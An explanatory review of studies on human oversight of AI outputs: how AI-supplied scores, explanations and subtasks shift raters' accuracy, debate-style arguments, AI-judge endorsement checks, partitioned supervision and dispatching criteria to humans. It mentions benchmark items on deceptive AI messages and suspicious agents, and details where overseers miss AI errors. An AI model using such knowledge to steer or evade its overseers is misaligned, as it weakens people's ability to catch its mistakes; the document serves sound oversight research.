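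## What happens when an AI supplies the scores and explanations?

A language model produces the claims in DxHF, the labels in EVALET and the receipts in SAURON. An overseer who uses such an aid must judge two AI outputs, the original and the aid. Suppose an AI judge gives plan A a score of 8 out of 10 for opening hours and explains that it checked every venue's website. An organiser who accepts this without looking up the hours approves the visit to the closed museum, but looking them up is the work the aid was meant to save.

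An aid like this can raise a person's overall accuracy and still make them a worse overseer. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *q*₁ be the person's accuracy in those cases and *q*₀ their accuracy in the cases the AI gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is then

*a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

Someone who copies every AI verdict is as accurate as the AI but has a *q*₀ of zero. For oversight, *q*₀ matters most.

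### 416 raters and two kinds of help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities on 3,957 items from eight datasets in six domains. The team, which is not the one that built DxHF, recruited 416 people through Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions. They used the most common answer among the three raters as the human verdict.

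In the first condition, raters worked without help. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and raters could not see which one the model favoured. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater, who also reviewed the final answer.

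The table shows the share of correct human verdicts on the items that the researchers held out for testing.

| Dataset | What people judged | No help | Three answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | 46% | 50% | 45% |
| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 85% | 83% | 84% |
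| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| FACTS | Factual questions that need a search | 80% | 53% | 77% |
| Diff-Aware | Fairness questions based on law and medicine | 38% | 69% | 72% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | 61% | 66% | 72% |

Across all 3,957 items, people were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with three answers and 64.5% with subtasks. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time. These totals are similar, but which items people got right changed a lot. The next table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 items.

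| | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet | of 653 | of 347 | of 1,000 |
| No help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| Compared with Gemini | of 634 | of 366 | of 1,000 |
| No help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 565 | 80 | 645 |

On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's three answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's subtasks. In both cases, people with help agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

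These percentages only approximate catch rates. Raters answered each question themselves instead of approving or rejecting an AI answer, so they could avoid the AI's mistake and make a different one. "Wrong" also refers to the answer each model gave when the researchers tested it separately, which could differ from the advice on the rater's screen. For FACTS and CulturalBench, the tested models could search the web but the assistants could not. This probably explains much of the drop on FACTS, where people with three answers did far worse than people with none.

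In the robot tasks, raters without help correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans that were described in detail. With help, they refused fewer of these plans (81.2% with three answers and 84.9% with subtasks), but they also wrongly refused fewer safe plans.

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison does not prove the help caused the change. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people rated the robot tasks without help, making about 175 judgements each, so one unusually careful or careless rater could shift the result. The team also found that its software had discarded 26% of the unassisted ratings for CulturalBench because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. Until they fixed it, this error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset.

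### Why the right alternative didn't help

When Sonnet's favourite of the three answers was wrong and one of the others was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Having the right answer on the screen should have made it easier to reject the wrong one. The raters weren't told which answer Sonnet favoured, so they can't simply have deferred to its ranking, but the reasons may have revealed its favourite.

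In one conversation, an AI told a user that eating disorders were "statistically less likely" in their demographic, which assumed that the user was male. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The dataset labels the second message deceptive, and all three people who judged it without help agreed. In its case for "not deceptive", Sonnet wrote that the AI had truthfully said it did not know. In its case for "deceptive", it wrote only that "one could argue" the earlier answer had implied a gender. Two of the three people who read these reasons chose "not deceptive".

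People often had little left to judge, although the subtasks were designed to leave them the uncertain parts. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most people only reviewed its answers. This can look like careful scoring on each criterion without adding a second opinion. In one item from Attune, Gemini had already answered that reply B was more empathetic and better overall. All three people who had this help chose B, while all three without it chose A, the reply the original user preferred. But the raters could not see the earlier conversation, so B may have been a reasonable choice.

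Raters did not always see all of the AI's reasoning, even when it was correct. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini had the correct answer, but the subtasks showed only parts of its reasoning. Each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

Each of these items required a single verdict. Nobody has run the same experiment with outputs that people score on several criteria, though people who receive a scorecard already filled in by an AI would be in much the same position as the CulturalBench raters.

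### Choosing between the person and the AI

Developers can also collect human and AI verdicts separately and choose between them, instead of using AI to help people judge. The possible gain depends on how often one is right when the other is wrong. Unassisted raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing the correct verdict whenever either was right would therefore raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

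Pairing a model with a second AI would be less useful than pairing it with a person. On the test items, a perfect choice between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would reach 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for either model paired with people, because the two models made more of the same mistakes. Showing people the AI's answers reduces the benefit of pairing in the same way. People who had seen Sonnet's answers were right on only about 7% of items when Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect choice between their answers and Sonnet's could reach only about 72%.

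Real selectors came nowhere near these ceilings. Shi and colleagues tried three main rules:

- Take whichever verdict comes with more confidence, after correcting for overconfidence.
- Take the human verdict whenever the AI's confidence falls below a cut-off.
- Predict from both confidence scores whether each verdict is right, and take the likelier one.

The researchers measured the AI's confidence in several ways, such as asking for it directly or checking how often five attempts gave the same answer. On the test items, the best rule for unassisted people and Sonnet scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone and 11 points below the ceiling. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, correction and pairing, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. That average overstates how well the rules perform, because the researchers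 picked the best rule for each combination by its test results. Methods that used a smaller model's internal activity also brought no consistent gain.

Confidence was a weak guide to error. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same figure for agreement among the human raters was 64%. The worst errors were those Sonnet made every time. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, and the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer each time.

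Assistance can also lead people to misjudge the cases that a selector sends them. In one item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager about the tips. The dataset labels the report honest, and all three unassisted people agreed. All three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted group. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a selector to pass the item to a person, but only an unassisted person would have corrected the mistake.

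### Evidence without a verdict

The fact-checking study at Google DeepMind shows which parts of an AI's output mislead people. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

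The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. One group of raters got no help, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output, with an average of 72 people per group. The table shows three of the ten groups. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the other two in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
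|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing people the AI's reasoning with its verdict helped them most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not remove the harm. A verdict with only a confidence score also caused significant overreliance, even though the scores were low and fairly accurate. People who saw only a verdict also did worse when the AI was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance.

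Showing search results and quotations together was the only display that clearly helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference, so the AI's choice of quotations seems to have been useful even when its conclusion was wrong. A person can read a quotation about a museum's opening hours and reach a different conclusion from the AI. But the quotations could mislead people if the AI chose only those that supported one side.

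The overall gain is less certain than a p-value of 0.023 would usually make it. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and with that many comparisons, it is fairly likely that one will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. The harm from full explanations is better established, with p-values below 0.001. Offering a bonus for accurate work, equal to an hour's pay, did not reduce that harm.

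### What routing and practice added

In this study, sending uncertain cases to people raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, majority votes by unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI, a gain of about 30 correct verdicts. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

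When people had search results and quotations for the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, and practice mattered. Unassisted raters scored 75.1% on the full set in the first round and 82.7% in a later one. When the uncertain sentences went to these practised raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so practice may account for much of the earlier gain from 89.3% to 91.3%.

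On the uncertain sentences, practised raters who saw the full display of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for practised raters without help. An organisation that tests an aid on newcomers could therefore keep using it after they have gained practice and it has started to lower their accuracy.

Routing also requires an AI that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The fact-checker met this condition on one kind of task. In the later study's eight datasets, which were more varied, the AI was often wrong with full confidence. Even in the DeepMind study, people checked only 15% of the sentences and did not see any mistakes the AI made confidently.

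### Arguments for both sides

One-sided explanations may persuade people too easily, so Jain and colleagues tested whether showing the case for each answer would help. They displayed two full AI reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. This did not cause overreliance, but it did not improve accuracy either. People who saw both reports were 64.9% accurate, compared with 67.3% for people who had no AI help, and the difference was not significant. The two reports together were twice as long as the next longest display, and people may have ignored them.

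The first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, gave more encouraging results. 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, whose answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each option.

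Overall, people were right 71% of the time, but would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%. That gap could be due to chance, but the group that had read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer and did significantly better on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs to be repeated. There was no sign of a matching loss on the questions the AI got right, but the probabilities people gave were less accurate overall.

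Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's own answer was wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had noticed contradictions in what it said or had worked out the answer from separate facts they got by questioning it. Looking for contradictions will work less well with a model that is consistently wrong.

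The 416-rater study also offered alternatives, with three answers to choose from, but people rarely chose the right one. This may be because Sonnet argued weakly for answers it judged wrong, while the model in this experiment was told to argue for each side. People may get a fair choice only when a model puts equal effort into arguing each side.

### Judging first

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which overreliance fell when people judged before seeing the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues propose this approach as a next step, but neither team tested it. Everyone in both experiments in *Confirmation bias* judged first. Without a comparison group, the results can show whether judging first is enough to prevent overreliance, but not whether it reduces it.

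It was not enough in the second experiment, which gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. For each question, people stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, updated the probability, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right on 75% of the questions.

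After the research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering some of them a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this. The researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe information that supports what one already thinks. A person who finds that three of the AI's four claims are true may trust the conclusion more, even if the mistake is in the fourth. The web pages people found may also have been misleading, since the AI may have learned the same errors from similar pages.

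Half of the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others, and did significantly worse in the first of two rounds. Experts thought only about 40% of these questions would usefully guide a non-expert. A checklist written by the AI under review can direct people to the sound parts of its answer.

After about 16 hours of research per person, neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Ten other people worked without any AI help and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw AI answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that AI answers hold back strong researchers. But if independent research reaches 73% and the AI reaches 75%, combining them ought to beat both, unless the researchers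 and the AI make the same mistakes or people stop using their own judgement.

### Another look at the 2022 result

In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, people who talked to an AI beat both the AI and people working alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses that experiment's data and suggests that they may have done so without judging the AI's answers at all. On the specialised exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the AI, and the same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment. If careful questioning had produced the gain, participants who had longer conversations should have done better.

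The suggested explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others. Alone, they score 40% + 60% × 0.25 = 55%. If the AI is right on 70% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, the two together score 40% + 60% × 0.7 = 82%. This is higher than either scores alone, even though the person caught no AI errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

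The advantage disappears as the AI improves. An AI that correctly answered every question the person knew, and 70% of the rest, would score 82% alone. In the newer experiments, the questions were so hard that most people had little knowledge to add, which would explain why they did no better than the AI.

Conversation length is indirect evidence, because people probably talk longer about harder questions and would get more of those wrong anyway. This account also doesn't explain the gain on the other task, which asked questions about a long story, because nobody could know those answers in advance. People may have had some other skill on that task that the AI lacked.

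With several criteria, the same strategy would mean that people score the criteria they know and accept the AI's scores on the others. An organiser who knows about budgets but not wheelchair access would check the costs and trust the AI on access, where mistakes are hardest for them to notice.

### Explanations and subjective criteria

The effect of an explanation may also depend on the criterion. Lane and colleagues studied people who used AI recommendations to screen against objective and subjective criteria, and found that narrative explanations raised adherence by 12 percentage points on the subjective ones. Higher adherence is overreliance only if the recommendation is wrong, and subjective criteria often have no agreed answer to check it against.

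The difference is plausible because an organiser can look up opening hours but has no similar way to check a well-written paragraph on why a plan is varied. If this holds more widely, a scorecard with explanations would make people's scores on matters of taste more alike by moving them towards the AI's opinion.

### Why endorsing a score is different from giving one

Developers often validate an AI judge by showing people its scores and reasons and asking whether they agree. In one such check, five annotators reviewed 254 criteria, and all five endorsed 225 of them (88.6%). This agreement may overstate the judge's accuracy because the annotators saw both the AI's reasoning and its verdict, the conditions that caused the most overreliance in the DeepMind study.

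Getting a score endorsed is also easier than matching the score a person would have given. Someone who would have given a plan 3 out of 5 for variety might accept either a 2 or a 4 if the explanation sounds sensible, so two judges who disagreed by two points could both be endorsed. And the five endorsements are not independent, because all the annotators read the same explanation.

The endorsement rate alone can't reveal how accurate the judge is. Let *a* be the share of its scores that are right, *c* the share of wrong scores to which at least one annotator objects, and *f* the share of right scores to which at least one objects. The share that all five endorse is

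*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose annotators object to 2% of correct scores (*f*). If they also object to every wrong score (*c* = 100%), an endorsement rate of 88.6% means the judge is right about 90% of the time. If they object to only 40% of wrong scores, the same rate means it is right about 75% of the time. The check measures neither *c* nor *f*, so it cannot distinguish these two cases.

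Asking people to endorse an AI judge's scores can still expose obvious mistakes, and the 29 criteria on which somebody objected are worth examining. The display also affects how many problems people report. EVALET's users listed more faults in a judge's evaluations when each passage had a separate verdict. But to estimate the judge's accuracy, annotators have to score the output before they see the judge's scores, as the investment bankers did. If that costs too much for every criterion, they could do it for a random sample.

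Planted errors would help here too. If the annotators accepted 85% of deliberately false scores that came with equally fluent reasons, their acceptance of 88.6% of the real scores would be almost no evidence that the judge is accurate.

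## Can the criteria be divided among different judges?

An organiser who understands budgets but not wheelchair access could ask someone else to check access. This adds expertise and stops one person's overall impression of a plan from influencing every score. Researchers have proposed three ways to avoid asking one person to judge everything. Specialists can rule out wrong answers, people can judge only the criteria where an AI most needs their help, or a non-expert can settle many small choices before the AI starts work. The published tests of these ideas involved almost no real overseers.

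### Ruling out one answer

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right when no single expert could mark all its answers. It builds on *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017), which showed that a program can learn to classify items from labels that name only a class the item does not belong to.

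The method needs multiple-choice questions with *K* options, exactly one of them right, and a specialist for each option. For every question, researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the right answer is known. Otherwise, that option is ruled out, and because the specialist was picked at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one excluded.

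The exclusions lead to an estimate of the AI's accuracy, *A*:

1. When the AI is right, its answer never matches the excluded option.
2. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the exclusion falls on that option with probability 1/(*K* − 1).
3. The share of answers that match the exclusion is therefore *m* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which rearranges to *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*m*.

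With four options and matches in 10% of cases, the estimate is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues use the equivalent formula *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), where *q* = 1 − *m* is the share of answers that avoid the excluded option.

The result estimates the system's accuracy over many questions but gives little information about any one answer. In the example, 30 of every 100 answers are wrong, but the exclusions expose only 10 of them. The estimate is also less precise, with a standard error of 9 percentage points from 100 exclusions, compared with 4.6 points from 100 fully marked answers. Matching the precision of one marked answer takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* exclusions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's accuracy. That is about 3.9 exclusions here, but 71 for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

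If every specialist can reliably confirm or reject their own option, as the paper assumes, researchers could check a single system more simply by sending each question to the specialist for the option the AI chose. That specialist's answer settles whether the AI was right, without a formula. Random exclusions make more sense when researchers want to collect judgements before the AI answers, or reuse them for many systems.

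### Tests without specialists

Yin and colleagues ran the experiments without specialists. They used questions with known answers and had software generate the exclusions. The table shows three of their tests of GPT-5-nano, with the average standard deviation of each estimate.

| Test | Accuracy on the full set | Estimate from marked answers | Estimate from as many exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10 options, samples of 300) | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 |
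| MedQA (4 options, samples of 300) | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 |
| GPQA (4 options, samples of 120) | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |

These results confirm the algebra, but they can't show whether real specialists would supply suitable exclusions. The noise became severe when an AI had to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries. On the original set of 496 reports, exclusions gave an estimate of 10.8% ± 16.5, compared with 19.4% ± 7.1 from marked answers. Combining both kinds of judgement, with more weight on the more precise one, generally gave the most stable estimates.

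Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide software that searches for better agent designs. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests. For each search method, the researchers tried both *q* and the converted estimate of accuracy as the score to maximise, and reported whichever did better, which biases the results upward. On GPQA, one search method reached 47.2% with *q* and 42.4% with the converted score. They attribute the gap to the converted score's larger variance, but the two scores always rank designs in the same order, so the gap is more likely due to chance or to how the search software responds to the size of the numbers.

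### Uneven and mistaken exclusions

The estimate fails if specialists choose which option to exclude. Let *b* be the probability that, when the AI is wrong, specialists exclude the option it picked. The formula then gives 1 − (*K* − 1)*b*(1 − *A*), which is correct only if *b* is 1/(*K* − 1). The table shows the resulting estimates for a system that is right 70% of the time on questions with four options.

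| Which options specialists exclude | *b* | Matches | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong option, evenly | 1/3 | 10% | 70% |
| Mostly absurd options that the AI rarely picks | 0.1 | 3% | 91% |
| Mostly tempting options that the AI often picks | 0.6 | 18% | 46% |

People who can choose which option to exclude will probably pick an obviously wrong one, which will make a mediocre system look excellent. Yin and colleagues avoid this by assigning the option at random. The problem could return if specialists in some fields were harder to reach or declined difficult cases.

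Mistakes by specialists also distort the estimate. The best evidence on how often people make such mistakes comes from *CLImage* (2023), a collection of photographs for which crowdworkers were shown four labels and chose one that did not fit. On a set with ten categories, they excluded the right label in 3.93% of cases, according to *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026). Random choice would exclude it in 10%. If a share *e* of exclusions fall on the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the estimate changes by −*e*(*KA* − 1). With ten options and *e* = 3.93%, a system that is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 59% of the time. Specialists may well make fewer mistakes than crowdworkers, but even a 1% error rate would lower this estimate by 8 points.

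The method divides up the possible answers to a question rather than the criteria for an output. A visit plan is not chosen from a fixed list with one right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest converting some open-ended problems into this form. For example, when software fails for an unknown reason, each engineer could say whether the fault lies in their own component.

### Sending people where they add most

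In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divide the judging by criterion. An AI scores every criterion, and a rule determines which few a person should also judge. They call this dispatching, and they tested it on reviews of research papers, split into ten aspects that include the rigour of the claims, originality, significance, clarity and ethics.

The simplest version of the rule starts from the part of a human rating that the AI's scores can't predict. For each aspect, it calculates

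value of asking a person = *β*² × *v*

where *v* is the variance of that unpredictable part and *β* is its effect on the paper's final score. If the final score depends linearly on the ratings, this product is exactly how much the person's rating would reduce the average squared error of the prediction.

Suppose clarity has a strong effect (*β* = 1) and the AI predicts people's clarity ratings well (*v* = 0.1), while originality has a slightly weaker effect (*β* = 0.8) and the AI predicts its ratings badly (*v* = 1). Asking a person about clarity is worth 0.1 and asking about originality is worth 0.64, so the person should judge originality. The size of the gap between human and AI scores does not matter by itself. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, that constant error can be subtracted without asking a person.

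The data came from 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Three AI models scored each paper on the ten aspects. The reviewers took no part in the experiment and had not rated the aspects separately, so Tan and colleagues had a language model extract aspect ratings from the old reviews. They predicted each paper's average reviewer score, from 1 to 10. The table shows the average error when GPT-5-mini supplied the AI scores and a linear model made the predictions.

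| How the human-rated aspects were chosen | Error with 2 aspects | Error with 3 aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rule | 0.486 | 0.475 |
| Fixed list (claims, originality, then significance) | 0.484 | 0.475 |
| Largest expected gap between human and AI | 0.564 | 0.545 |
| At random | 0.580 | 0.551 |
| Largest effect on the score (*β* alone) | 0.616 | 0.564 |

The error was 0.711 with the AI's scores alone and 0.481 with all ten human ratings and no AI. Three well-chosen human ratings plus the AI's scores predicted the result about as well as all ten human ratings. Choosing aspects by *β* alone often did worse than choosing them at random, probably because an aspect can have a large effect per point yet rarely vary.

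The rule did not beat the fixed list. With three aspects, it selected claims, originality and significance for every paper, so a conference could get the same result by printing those three on its review form. The rule was useful because it found the list from data. The fixed list matches the rule's own ranking, so it may have been drawn up with knowledge of the results, and a committee guessing in advance might choose a worse list.

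The reduction in error from 0.711 to 0.475 also exaggerates what a person would add, because the ratings came from the same reviews as the scores they were used to predict. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using the ratings from one review to predict the average score given by the other reviewers. Adding all ten of that reviewer's ratings to the AI's scores reduced the error by only 0.016 to 0.043 points. Ratings of two aspects achieved 86% to 94% of this improvement. The improvement was small partly because one reviewer's ratings are a noisy predictor of other reviewers' scores.

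### Rare but serious faults

The dispatching rule never selected ethics. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it, so the ratings hardly varied and asking about it would have added almost nothing. The rule would skip many hard requirements for the same reason. If only one visit plan in fifty has an access problem, access explains little of the variation in past scores, but the plan with the problem is still useless to a visitor in a wheelchair.

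Tan and colleagues recommend protecting such criteria, so that a person always judges them whatever the rule recommends. Protecting ethics added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by at most 0.0071. Somebody must still decide which criteria to protect, and they can't rely on past scores to do so, because those scores reflect what influenced earlier reviewers, including their biases.

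If no person checks a criterion, the judgment on it depends entirely on the AI, which may make the same mistake on every paper. The researchers suggest giving a random sample of papers a full human review to find such mistakes. They do not claim that dispatching saves time, because a reviewer has to read most of a paper before judging even one aspect.

### Settling the wishes first

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has non-experts make some of their judgements before the work is done. A person who wants a website starts with a sentence such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system divides the project into a tree, with branches such as core functions and user experience, and asks small questions at the end of each branch. The person picks or ranks options, or answers that they don't know or don't care.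 After each set of answers, the system summarises the person's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. Finally, it writes a specification for an AI coding tool to follow.

The researchers measured success by comparing each specification with a hidden target. They had language models write target documents based on real websites and split each into separate requirements. The alignment score is the share of these requirements that the new specification meets, according to an AI judge. The table shows the average over 37 test cases.

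| Model that wrote the specification | Coding tool, no conversation | Free-form conversation | Question tree | Gain over conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% |

The 54% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is the largest of these relative gains and amounts to 19.5 percentage points. Free-form conversation was a weak baseline for Gemini, which did better with no conversation. Compared with Gemini without conversation, the question tree's gain is 19%.

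The published totals are also hard to reconcile with the scores for the specification's five parts. With GPT-5, the question tree scores 0.077 to 0.128 higher than free-form conversation on each part but 0.167 higher overall, which is impossible if the parts have the same weights in every case. The weights may have varied between cases, or there may be an error. A simple average of the five parts would put Gemini's gain at 31% instead of 54%.

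The users in these 37 cases were all simulated by DeepSeek-R1, a language model playing a non-expert who had been given the target document. In a check on 272 questions, it agreed with human annotators 67.7% of the time, not far below the 72.2% agreement between annotators. But those annotators also answered from a target document. Real users often discover what they want only after seeing some outputs, and a simulated user who already knows what it wants can't reproduce that.

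One real non-expert used the system on ten cases, also working from given requirements. The alignment score rose as this person answered more questions, but they did not try free-form conversation for comparison. In one case, a tool for monitoring website speed, the system asked how to define "slow" and offered choices such as "time to first byte". When the person said they didn't understand, the system simplified the questions and marked some options as recommended. The person accepted the recommendation on two of the three questions. The specification then contained decisions that appeared to be the user's but were largely the AI's.

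### Why a good specification is not a check

A coding tool may not build what the specification describes. Zhou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from specifications written with and without the question tree. The same model then judged the websites, and the share of requirements it scored as met rose from 0.338 without the tree to 0.656 with it. Human judges, who scored only the websites that ran, also gave higher scores to those based on the question tree. But even those websites failed about a third of their requirements by the AI judge's count.

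A non-expert may be unable to see these failures. One specification in the paper, for a university website, requires stored passwords to be encrypted. Anyone can agree to that requirement, but the login page looks the same whether or not the programmer has met it. Checking it means inspecting the code or the database. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully study supervision of the code, and they say the method is not intended for safety-critical work.

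The specification can still make later checking easier, because the overseer has a list of what the product should contain. The organiser could decide in advance that every venue must be open, accessible and booked, then have people with the right knowledge check each point in the finished plan.

### What falls between the judges

Dividing the criteria works best when each can be judged alone. In the earlier example of the museum whose step-free entrance closes at noon, one judge could correctly confirm the opening hours and another the step-free access. A single judge checking both might notice the conflict, but two specialists who each see only their own question have no reason to look for it.

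The number of possible conflicts grows quickly as criteria are added. Ten criteria form 45 pairs, and if ten judges take one criterion each, none of them examines any pair together. A judge with three criteria covers three pairs, so covering all 45 would take at least 15 such judges, each reading the whole output. Adding one person who reads everything and looks only for conflicts and omissions would usually take less work. That person needn't repeat the specialists' checks but must know enough to see how their answers fit together.

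Specialists' scores can also be hard to combine. A strict judge's 6 may mean the same as a lenient judge's 8, which matters if the rule has a cut-off. A judge who uses the full range from 1 to 10 will influence an average more than one who stays between 6 and 8, even if their criteria have equal weights. These differences would show up if all the judges first scored the same few sample plans.

Even when the judges' scores are comparable, someone still has to decide the trade-offs. Suppose the access specialist recommends a wheelchair taxi that puts the visit 20 euros per person over budget. If the budget is a hard requirement, the organiser must change the plan. Otherwise, they must decide whether easier travel is worth the money. The access specialist can say how much walking the taxi saves, and the person checking costs can confirm the price, but neither has the authority to make that choice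 for the group.

Partitioned supervision avoids this decision, since every question has one right answer. In the question tree, the AI reconciles the user's separate answers when it writes the specification, so the user has to read the specification to find out which wishes the AI overrode. In the dispatching experiment, a statistical model fitted to past scores weighed the criteria. For real use, Tan and colleagues want a qualified person to decide, using the AI's scores, the human judgements and a record of which criteria no person checked. They did not test whether someone with this information would decide better than someone who had read the whole paper.
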